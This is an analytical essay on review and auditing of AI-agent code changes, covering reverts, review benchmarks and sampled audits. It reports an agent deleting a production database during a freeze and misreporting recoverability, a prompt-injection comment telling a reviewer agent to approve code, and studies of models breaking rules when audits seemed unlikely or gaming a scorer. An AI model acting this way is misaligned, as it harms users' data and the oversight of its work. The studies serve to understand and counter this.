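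Agents can do some of this reading. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the pull requests that introduced the bug, along with the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The company doesn't report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of 2,800 suspect changes, engineers would still have 140 to check.

In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude to investigate failures in the company's automatic build and test system. By his account, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. At ten one evening, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced this to a feature flag that someone had switched on that morning, and said it was safe to switch back. The engineer asked his colleague to do that, and three minutes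 later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

The 14 minutes start when someone or something opens an incident. In this example, the flag had been on for at least ten hours by then, so faster diagnosis could have shortened the delay only slightly. The engineer also says that Claude's first explanation isn't always right.

### Removing the change without breaking later work

A revert is simple if nobody has touched the same code since. Assume that each later merge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. If the team merges $m$ changes a day and discovers the fault after $d$ days, the chance that the revert meets at least one later change is

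$$1 - 0.999^{\,m \times d}.$$

| Merges per day | After one day | After seven days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 | 4% | 24% |
| 400 | 33% | 94% |

A team that merges 400 changes a day therefore has much less time to revert a change before later work touches the same code. If the merges are spread over an eight-hour day and a reader objects after four hours, the chance that later work has already touched that code is about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent at 40 merges a day. After seven days at 400 a day, an average of 2.8 later changes have touched it. The limit of 300 unread merges would also help. If the engineers read the oldest changes first, at most about 300 merges would follow a change before they reached it, which limits the chance of overlap to about 26 percent.

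The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, and it affects the risk as much as the number of merges does. If a repository is so large or well divided that the rate is 1 in 10,000, a team merging 400 changes a day has the same risk as the table shows for a team merging 40. At a rate of 1 in 100, a team merging 40 a day has a 33 percent risk after one day.

The formula also treats every merge as independent, although developers and agents tend to return to the same files. Suppose half of all changes are in code that nobody touches again, and the other half are in busy code where the rate is 1 in 500. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but after a week at 400 merges a day, only about 50 percent of the changes being reverted have later work on top of them, instead of 94 percent. A change to busy code, however, will almost certainly have later work on top of it.

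Many faults take longer than a week to appear. Half of the follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues saw within 30 days came after the first week. When a fault appears that late, the team merging 400 changes a day should expect later changes to get in the way of undoing the one that caused it.

When that happens, engineers can revert the later changes too, or write a repair that leaves them in place. With agents, the repair takes much less effort to write. But an ordinary revert restores code that the team has already run, whereas a repair that works around later changes is new code, which someone ought to read. (A low revert rate may therefore mean only that reverting has become difficult, which makes it a poor way to judge a review rule.) Liu and colleagues found that agents' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues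 as they removed.

A team can also roll the whole system back to an earlier version. This is quick and doesn't require finding the faulty change, but it also removes every good change made since that version. An hour after the fault, the team with 400 merges a day would lose about 50 changes. After seven days it would lose 2,800, and the rollback might do more damage than the fault.

An agent can most easily write instructions for undoing a change while it still has the details. Anthropic's PR Steward is an agent that fixes failing checks and responds to review comments on pull requests. After each push, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). A team could require similar instructions with every merge, but someone would have to update them if later work changed the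 same code.

### What no revert restores

Reverting a change restores the code but does not undo what the program did while the change was live. If the program deleted customer records, someone has to restore them from a backup. The backup lacks any records added since it was made, so engineers also have to combine it with the current data. If the change converted records to a new format, reverting can make matters worse, because the old code may not be able to read them.

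If an agent accidentally commits a password to a public repository, reverting the commit leaves the password in the project's history and in any copies other people have made. The owner has to replace the password and find out whether anyone used it. If a project has published a faulty package, people who installed it keep the fault until they update. Once customers have read a mistaken email, the company can only send a correction.

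A case from July 2025 shows how much can depend on preparation. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote that the rollback had worked.

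Replit's rollback could restore the data because it covered the database as well as the code. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, returning to an earlier checkpoint also discarded later changes to the database. Reverting the app's code alone would have left the database empty. SFist (2025) reported that the chief executive then announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback.

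The agent deleted the data by running commands directly on the database, so no rule about reviewing merges would have stopped it. Agents and their tools have also changed a great deal since then, and one case can't show how often such deletions happen now. But it is a good reason for a team to rehearse a rollback, so that it learns whether its backups include the data and doesn't have to rely on an agent's opinion of what is recoverable.

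Separating the data from the code that handles it also makes recovery easier. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* points out that Anthropic's new version control system keeps its data in established storage services, although Claude presumably wrote most of the system's code. The author would be very surprised if Anthropic couldn't recover from a bug that scrambled the data, but adds that this kind of recovery has to be designed into the system.

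### Merged but not yet live

These outside effects mostly happen after deployment, when a team puts a change on the systems that people use, which can be days after the merge. If the online shop's tests catch the double charge between the merge and deployment, no customer loses money, and the engineers only have to remove or repair the code.

Anthropic's post-merge tests depend on this interval. Anthropic says hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge while a test runs, according to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French article that translates part of the company's post. By the time a change passed its tests, the main branch it was tested against would be out of date. The company's account, as relayed by @IT and the French article, doesn't include how many faults the post-merge tests catch or miss.

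In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou agrees that a queue that handles one change at a time can't keep up with agents, but he wants to make it faster and parallel instead of removing it. He thinks the merge is the only point left where a team can decide what belongs in the main branch. He runs a company that sells merge queues, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

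For the hypothetical team, testing after the merge may make the faults that tests catch only slightly harder to remove. If the tests take an hour and the team merges 50 changes in that time, there is about a 5 percent chance that later work already builds on a fault by the time they catch it. Faults that the tests miss are much harder to remove, but the same tests would also have missed them before the merge.

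A team can also give a new feature to its own staff before customers. Willison reports that the Claude Code team does this, and still reviews critical changes manually. But an early release to staff gives little warning if their version hides the fault. Staff didn't catch the forgetfulness bug, partly because the testers were not all running the version customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact public version.

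The strongest evidence that many agent changes can go live without trouble comes from another company account. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* describes a two-week sprint in August in which Claude looked for causes of slowness in Anthropic's chat service and wrote the fixes. The team merged more than 3,000 changes, about 300 per working day, and reports that none caused a customer-facing incident or rollback. It put risky changes behind nearly 200 temporary feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first. If a flagged change had caused a problem, the team could have switched off that change alone, however many others it had merged since.

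Humans approved every change in the sprint, so it was not a test of commit-then-review. The work was also unusually easy to check because Claude often had a number to improve, such as the count of processor instructions, and an automatic check could reject any later change that made it worse. By the rule used earlier for track records, 3,000 changes without an incident put the upper bound on the incident rate at about 1 in 1,000, provided the team noticed every incident and the changes could fail independently. That is a very good result for speed improvements, but it is weak evidence about changes that delete or convert data.

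Feature flags help less with those changes. Switching off a flag stops the new code from running again, but it doesn't restore records the code has already deleted. Flags also need maintenance, because until engineers remove a flag, they have to keep the old code working alongside the new. Otherwise, switching the flag off may cause a fault. The team had removed more than half of its flags by the end of the sprint.

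## What approval before merge adds

Approval before merge lets a reviewer keep a faulty change out, so nobody builds on it and it never reaches users. It probably doesn't help the reviewer notice more faults, since the code is the same an hour after the merge. Keeping a change out matters most when a revert can't fully undo its effects, such as when it deletes customer records.

A reviewer can also question the purpose of a change while it is still easy to replace. Suppose an agent speeds up the online shop's slow product search by keeping a second copy of the catalogue in memory. The code works, but a colleague who knows the database sees that a missing index caused the slowness and that the copy will sometimes show old prices. If she says so before the merge, the agent can replace the change in minutes. A week after the merge, the recommendations page and the stock report may both read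 from the copy, and she now has to argue for removing it, whereas before the merge the agent had to justify adding it. She may decide that removing it isn't worth the trouble.

Both benefits depend on someone reading the change and understanding it well enough to object.

### How often people review agent code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review by a person or a machine, 22.7 percent had reviews only from agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9 percent.

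As with Apache's unanswered commits, code with no recorded review may still have been read, since the study counted even a silent approval as no review. Human comments may not show that someone assessed the code, either. Of those comments, 28.4 percent gave instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing style check, and the category for human review also included remarks like "thanks".

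The low overall figure partly reflects which projects received the agents' work. In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the agent ones and 30.8 percent of the human ones. Their totals imply that people visibly took part in only about 10 percent of agent pull requests in the other repositories. In the repositories with both kinds, the content of people's comments differed more than their rate of participation. On agent pull requests, 25.9 percent of human comments steered an agent, compared with 1.6 percent on human pull requests.

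These pull requests date mostly from the first seven months of 2025, and practice may have changed quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different collection of repositories for longer. In those repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to around 14 percent by early 2026, about the same as for human pull requests.

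But the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the change in 40.1 percent of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author, as a sponsor should. Agents may also have written some of the reviews under people's names, as happened at Bashi AI.

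### Why a low merge rate proves little

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compares agent and human reviewers using the same 2025 dataset as Duma's team. Among pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or request for changes, projects merged 45.2 percent of the 281 reviewed only by agents and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The paper concludes that review agents should support human reviewers instead of replacing them.

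That advice may be sound, but merge rate is a weak measure of review quality. A reviewer who approves everything will have a higher merge rate than one who rejects changes with fatal flaws. The rate also depends on whether anyone wanted the change. If a maintainer likes a proposed feature, she comments, asks for revisions and merges it. If nobody is interested, the only comments come from a bot that reviews everything, and the pull request stays open until someone closes it. Lack of interest then explains both the missing human review and the failure to merge.

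The data partly fit this explanation. About 20 percent of the changes in the agent-only group were still open, twice the share in the human-only group. Excluding open changes, the merge rate is 56.4 percent for the agent-only group and 76.0 percent for the human-only group, so the gap narrows only from 23 points to 20. But maintainers also close changes they don't want, and the data don't distinguish those from changes that a reviewer showed to be faulty.

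Chowdhury and Ferdous suspect that noisy comments contributed to the gap. In 59 of the 98 agent-only pull requests that were closed without merging, at most 30 percent of the comments raised what the researchers classed as an important problem. They didn't count this for the 127 merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether noise was more common in the closed ones. Several of the "review agents" were security scanners, and GitHub's own scanner accounted for 36 of the 98 closed pull requests.

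### Tests on known faults

A more direct test gives a reviewer a change that contains a known fault and checks whether the reviewer finds it. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench for this purpose in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), using bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then gave a review agent that change, its description and the repository as it stood at the time, without telling the agent that there was a bug. The agent ranked its findings by severity, and three language models voted on whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

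On 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7 percent.

Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of those. The other half were discovered only after the merge, and Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of them. Any review before the merge had missed that second half, so the agent would have added a great deal. But it missed about a fifth of the bugs that reviewers had caught, which suggests that people and agents catch partly different bugs. The benchmark can't show which would do better overall, because it includes only bugs that people eventually found.

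Results were up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 tasks from a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large pull requests. The score doesn't count false alarms, which would matter to the hypothetical team. If 18 of the team's 400 daily merges need a fix, a reviewer that caught 64.2 percent of those faults would miss only about six. But at five comments per change, it would produce 2,000 comments a day, and a person or another agent would have to decide which were right.

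Results for security faults vary just as widely. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent. OpenAI's security-focused harness lowered detection by 8.3 points, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7, at a higher cost. A team therefore learns very little from being told that an agent reviewed a change unless it also knows which model and harness were used.

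*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates, with the best systems catching about a third of known faults. The strongest model tested was the older GPT-5.2, and it ran in simple harnesses that had it either review the diff in one pass or also criticize and revise its own review. The judging models rated 78.0 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known faults. Because sensible comments don't show that a reviewer catches faults, a team should test it on past faults from the team's own code.

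### The argument against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents have made routine human review unnecessary. He draws three claims from earlier work and presents no new data.

Monperrus first claims that agents can meet every goal of review more cheaply than people: finding faults, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. His evidence on finding faults comes partly from SWE-bench, where agents resolve real issues from open-source projects. That is easier than reviewing in one respect, because the agent starts with a report that something is wrong. CRBugBench is closer to reviewing, and the rapid improvement it found supports his claim better. His claim about spreading knowledge is weaker. An agent can explain every change, but colleagues learn from the explanations only if they read them. Monperrus himself expects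 less informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

His second claim is that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and they can't see subtle errors in code that looks right and passes its tests, so they approve it. The growing review queues support the point about volume. He also cites earlier research at Microsoft that concluded reviews seldom find deep bugs. The data behind CRBugBench offer a partial check. After removing bot comments and other unsuitable material, Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 human review threads, and 865 (10 percent) identified a bug. So most review comments are about something else, as Monperrus says, but people do stop real bugs before the merge.

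Finally, Monperrus claims that human review of routine changes now takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for a response. Meanwhile, people have fewer faults left to catch as agents improve. But a model that misses a fifth of the bugs people caught still leaves some for reviewers to find. Monperrus doesn't estimate how many faults only a person would catch or how much harm they do, so he hasn't shown that reviewing routine changes is no longer worth the time.

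He wants an independent agent to check every change in place of human approval. He would still require a person for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which someone named must be legally accountable. He and his critics therefore mostly disagree about how many changes still need a person, which is a narrower dispute than his title suggests.

### Which objections have evidence behind them

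Bristowe objects in *Code review is theater now*, on Octopus Deploy's blog, that an agent reviewing another agent's code may share its blind spots. Monperrus accepts the risk and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. If each agent missed 36 percent of faults, two together would miss 13 percent if their misses were independent, but still 36 percent if they had exactly the same blind spots.

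In CRBugBench, using several agents improved detection by only 4.7 percent, at 5.55 times the cost. That is far less improvement than we would expect if the agents' errors were independent. The result fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the agents may have divided the work, and the five-comment limit may have hidden some of the gain. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own faults, since the tasks go back to 2015 and much of the code predates coding agents.

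Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change should exist. The evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents trusted a misleading description, but human reviewers often lack context too. Only 18 percent of respondents in the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports said reviewers regularly had enough to judge a change's effect on the wider system. Bristowe argues that reviewers tend to check syntax and structure without asking whether the code is needed.

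Still, reviews do more than correct style. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to classify 19,007 comments on agent pull requests from the same 2025 dataset. The model classified 38.5 percent as concerning functionality and logic, and 10 percent as requests to undo something, such as by restoring a file. Requests like these are easiest to satisfy before the merge. A sponsor can settle a task's purpose before the agent starts, but can't foresee every unnecessary edit.

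Legal accountability doesn't always require approval before merge. It depends on rules, so no benchmark can settle it, and Monperrus already makes an exception for it. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and only 14 percent chose the person who approved it. A requester can be accountable for a change under either review rule, unless a law or contract requires a signature before merge.

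Monperrus also warns that an attacker can hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, a danger that human reviewers don't face. He concedes that no complete defence exists. For a project that accepts code from strangers, this is a strong reason to keep requiring a person's approval before merge.

Many organisations already use both agent and human review. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, while 82 percent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merge. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent reported both practices. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner also reports that 74 percent always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This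 removes false alarms, but a person who looks only at flagged problems will not see faults the tool missed.

### How approval becomes a formality

The 82 percent figure doesn't show how closely people read the code. In the same survey, 58 percent said reviewers understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

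Agarwal and colleagues drew on 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to propose how careful review turns into rubber-stamping. When people have more changes to review, they spend less time on each and begin to skim. Agents' code is often tidy and idiomatic, which makes reviewers less wary. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the codebase, so they are less able to judge the next change. The researchers built this theory from what practitioners wrote and present it as a set of hypotheses to test.

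*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) looked for this kind of decline in the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. When all reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest, while inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because reviewers had a longer queue.

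Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, but the agents may also have improved. The fall in comments doesn't show whether reviewers became less careful, because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, however carefully the reviewer has read the code. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers were missing more faults.

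This result and the finding that fewer agent changes now go unreviewed can both be true, because the two studies measured different things, mostly in different months. A project can review more of its agents' changes while reviewing each one less closely.

A hasty approval can be worse than none, because it leaves a misleading record. Suppose the hypothetical team spends 90 seconds reviewing each of its 400 daily changes and catches one fault in ten. It would stop about two of the 18 faulty changes and approve the other 16. Anyone who later looks for the cause of a problem may skip those 16 because a colleague appears to have checked them. Under commit-then-review with a proper record, the same changes would appear as unread.

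### Checking against something outside the diff

Suppose an agent changes how the online shop calculates discounts and writes tests for the new code. It wrongly assumes in both that the discount applies before tax, so the tests pass. A reviewer who reads only the diff will find nothing wrong, but one who works through a real invoice or checks the pricing policy will find the error in a few minutes.

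Reviewers seem to rely more on their own reasoning about the code when an agent wrote it. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what most often convinced them that they had checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-authored pull requests, the most common answer was being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (55.2 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for human-authored ones). For human-authored pull requests, it was tests that covered the risky behaviour (41.0 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for AI-authored ones).

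Reviewers reported using about as many methods to verify complicated logic in AI-authored code as in human code, but the methods differed. While 52.6 percent would trust a human author's reasoning, only 15.0 percent would trust AI output because it passed its tests. The share who ran or inspected tests rose from 52.1 percent for human code to 65.0 percent for AI-authored code, and the share who rewrote part of the logic themselves rose from 11.1 to 20.5 percent. When reviewers ranked activities by how much review time they took, they ranked running the code and examining the surrounding files higher for AI-authored changes, and reading the description lower. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9 percent would block an AI-authored change and 19.4 percent would block a human one. These answers describe what reviewers believe they do, and reviewers under heavy load may do less.

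Agents may also benefit from exploring the code further. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7 percent of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Prompts that encouraged agents to explore further improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and raised costs by about 10 percent. Adding more agents improved detection less.

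## What a sampled audit can detect

The ten engineers can read only 60 of the 400 changes they merge each day, so what they find depends heavily on which 60 they read. At Apache, developers chose for themselves. They might open a diff because it touched code they knew or because the summary looked worrying. Choosing this way can find faults quickly, but it reveals little about the changes nobody opened. If three of the 60 chosen changes are faulty, the other 340 may have a lower fault rate because the readers picked the worrying ones, or a higher rate because they avoided the long and tedious ones.

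In a sampled audit, software draws the 60 at random after the merge. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, tells auditors to give every item a chance of selection, so that the sample can represent the whole. The fault rate among the 60 is then the best estimate of the rate among the other 340.

When people choose which changes to review, they can neglect a whole class of changes that a random sample would include as often as any other. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at agent pull requests that changed both a program and the files that configure where it runs. Between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of them merged without human inspection, although a fault in such a change can disable the automatic tests. Even among outside contributors with no special rights, the odds of a human review were 63.7 percent lower if the contributor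 was an agent.

An audit can remove faults, measure how common they are, and deter carelessness. Nobody appears to have published a trial of random post-merge audits on agent-written code, so estimates of how well audits do these things rest mostly on calculation. The calculations for the hypothetical team assume that 4 percent of merges are faulty, slightly less than the share of agent merges that needed a verified fix, and that the detection rate is one half.

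### Removing faults

At 4 percent, 400 merges bring 16 faults a day. A random 60 contain 2.4 of them on average, and the readers notice 1.2. The share of faults they remove is

$$\frac{60}{400} \times 0.5 = 7.5\%.$$

Almost 15 faults a day stay in the code, or 74 in a five-day week. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, explains that a company can be sure of every item only if it inspects every item. For code, even full inspection isn't enough, because engineers who read all 400 changes would still miss eight of the 16 faults. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, the risk that an auditor examines a faulty document and fails to recognise the fault.

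Random selection is also a poor way to choose which changes to read if the only aim is to remove faults. Engineers who used hunches to pick changes with twice the average fault rate would find 2.4 faults a day in the same ten hours.

Factories get more out of a random sample because they use the results to accept or reject the whole lot it came from. NIST, the US standards institute, traces this method, called acceptance sampling, to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, so the statistician Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot.

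The team could treat each day's merges as a batch and hold back the release if readers found four or more faults in the sample. This rule would stop the release on about 3 percent of ordinary days. If the fault rate doubled to 8 percent, it would stop only 22 percent of releases, because 60 readings are too few to tell a bad day from a normal one. After a rejection, reading the other 340 changes would take nearly six working days. Western Electric, the former telephone equipment maker, warned in its inspection guidance that emergency screening of this kind is almost never economical. The company saw routine inspection mainly as a way to check whether the manufacturing process was under control.

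### Measuring the fault rate

A sample is much better at that second task. In seven working days the engineers read 420 changes and find about eight faults, an observed rate of 2 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{420}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Since the readers notice half the faults, the true rate is about twice the observed one, or 4 percent, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the agent is slightly better or worse than a person, but it is good enough to detect a serious problem. Suppose the team investigates whenever it finds 14 or more faults in a week. At the usual fault rate, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one week in 20. If an update to the agent doubled the rate, the readers would have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least 14 faults in the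 first week, and about a 95 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the first two weeks.

The total number of merges barely affects this precision. The PCAOB likewise notes that population size has virtually no effect on the sample size auditors need, unless the population is very small. But the share of faults removed falls as the number of merges increases.

| Merges per day | Faults per day | Faults found in 60 readings | Share removed | Margin after seven days |
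|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 16 | 1.2 | 7.5% | ±1.3 points |
| 4,000 | 160 | 1.2 | 0.75% | ±1.3 points |
| 17,000 | 680 | 1.2 | 0.18% | ±1.3 points |

Ten engineers reading a sample of changes could therefore measure the fault rate at a company that merges as many changes as Anthropic, but they would remove almost none of the faults.

Smaller samples save time but miss more. Haney, writing about audits of payment claims, describes a "probe sample" of perhaps 30 items, which an analyst expands into a full sample if the error rate exceeds a threshold such as 5 percent. With that threshold, the engineers would expand their sample after finding two faults in 30 readings. If the fault rate had doubled, they would find two or more only about a third of the time. Probe samples are designed for common or obvious errors, but faults in code are often rare and hard to spot.

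Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect errors to be rare. As AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* explains, they set the lowest error rate they would find unacceptable, and if the sample contains no errors, they assume the actual rate is lower. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low.

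The calculation is the same as for an agent's clean record, except that it assumes the auditor recognises every deviation. If the auditor recognised only half of them, the engineers would need about 120 clean readings.

An audit of this size misses most rare, severe faults. If one merge in 1,000 contains a serious fault, the team merges 0.4 serious faults a day and finds one about every 33 working days, by which time it has merged 13. The team would need the 6,000 clean readings calculated earlier to rule out a rate that high. A month of audits without alarming findings is therefore good evidence that ordinary quality hasn't dropped sharply, but very weak evidence that no change is about to delete customer records.

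### Deterring carelessness

An audit can also prevent faults that its readers would never have found, if the prospect of it makes people more careful. Tax authorities rely on this when they examine a small share of returns. The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. For someone indifferent to risk, carelessness stops paying when

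$$p \times f > g,$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught, $f$ is the penalty and $g$ is the gain.

This model fits the human sponsor better than the agent. Suppose a sponsor should read each change for ten minutes before it merges, and that this reading would catch half the faults. If she skips it, she saves ten minutes and lets an extra fault through in about 2 changes out of 100. The auditors have a 7.5 percent chance of finding that fault. The chance that one skipped reading leads to a finding is thus $0.02 \times 0.075 = 0.0015$, and the penalty would have to cost her more than

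$$\frac{10 \text{ minutes}}{0.0015} \approx 6{,}700 \text{ minutes},$$

or about 111 hours. No sensible team would punish a single fault that severely, especially as most faults happen to careful sponsors too.

The team can do better by auditing the sponsor's reading directly. Whenever the software selects one of her merges, an auditor asks her, without warning, to explain what the change does. If this always exposes a change she hasn't read, her chance of being caught is 15 percent, and a penalty of just over an hour is enough to deter her. Reviewing a week's merges again with a colleague would take her longer than that.

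Becker also considered whether to catch more offenders or punish them harder. Catching people is expensive, so if only the product of $p$ and $f$ mattered, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and punish them severely. But he noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks.

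An agent has no free hour to lose, so a team needs a substitute for that penalty. It can withdraw permissions after a bad finding, for example by no longer letting the agent merge changes to payment code. This protects the repository whether or not the agent responds to it. Becker makes the same point about prison, which reduces offences at least for a while because the prisoner can't commit them. However, withdrawing permissions gives no reason to expect better code elsewhere.

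The team could also describe the audit and its penalty in the agent's instructions, but that can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, eleven of the twelve models complied at least 96 percent of the time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, about what a buyer would save by breaking the rule. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4. With a likely audit and a larger fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100 percent.

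Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller drops in other models may be due to chance. The task was also to buy toner, and breaking the rule saved the company money. A coding agent seldom has such a clear reason to break a rule. Still, a team has little reason to tell an agent the odds of an audit when the team can state the rule instead. News of actual enforcement was more effective. In a version with a more neutrally worded rule, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 percent. An instruction file could similarly describe a real finding and its consequences.

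Okamoto and colleagues also found that in 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the rule appeared in the model's stated reasoning before the model broke it. If coding agents do the same, auditors could find many deliberate breaches with little effort by searching the agents' transcripts, though they would not find honest mistakes this way.

Later training comes closest to a penalty in Becker's sense, though usually only the vendor can apply it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to get high scores from an automatic scorer that could be fooled. They audited a random share of answers by replacing the score with one from a more reliable scorer and subtracting a fine if the first score had been inflated. They varied how often they audited but kept the average fine constant. Independent judges then compared the trained models' answers with the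 original model's. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the share of trained models' answers that the judges preferred by about 4 percentage points. When only 2 percent of answers were audited and fines were very large, that share was 67.2 percent, barely above the 66.6 percent with no audits.

The researchers think this was partly because a few enormous fines made the training erratic, which is a different effect from deterrence. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote no code. The result suggests that a vendor training on its customers' audit findings would do better with many small corrections than with a few drastic ones, but that would need testing on a coding agent.

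The effect of any penalty also depends on how a team counts findings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated online marketplaces in which language models acted as sellers and buyers' complaints hurt their reputations. It compared several penalty rules against a seller instructed to exploit them. When the penalty applied only after complaints crossed an alarm level, the seller made false claims at a rate of 0.52 to 0.71. When every complaint above a small allowance drew a penalty, the rate was 0.24 to 0.35. The team's alarm at 14 faults is therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation but a bad threshold for punishment. No rule worked once complaints were indistinguishable from noise, so auditors should confirm a fault before penalizing anyone for it.

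### When copies of an agent repeat a mistake

The 7.5 percent figure treats every fault as separate. But the copies of an agent tend to share their mistakes, so one finding can lead to many repairs. Suppose the agent keeps building database queries in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. Each faulty merge has a 7.5 percent chance that the software draws it and the reader notices. On average, the team will therefore have merged

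$$\frac{1}{0.075} \approx 13$$

copies of the mistake, including the one it found, when the first finding comes. This holds however often the agent makes the mistake. If it does so four times a day, the finding comes after about three working days, and if it does so once a week, after about 13 weeks.

The engineers can then search every merge by the same model for the same pattern and repair all 13. When a shared fault has a recognisable form, the audit therefore removes far more copies than reviewers find in the sample. But 12 copies were already in the code, and some may have been live for months and be hard to revert. If readers notice the mistake only a tenth of the time, the average rises to 67 copies.

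*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each of six models had its own profile of recurring security faults, which carried over from one type of application to another. A fault found in the online shop's checkout is therefore a reason to search the stock report for the same kind of fault.

The search should probably also include other models' work. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools. Every folder-watching script, whichever model wrote it, let a configuration setting direct it to files it should not touch. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found similar faults across models and gives their training data as the most plausible cause. Models can share a set of weaknesses and still differ in how often they show each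 one.

The PCAOB similarly tells financial auditors to count deviations and consider the cause of each one. An irregularity ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than an honest error.

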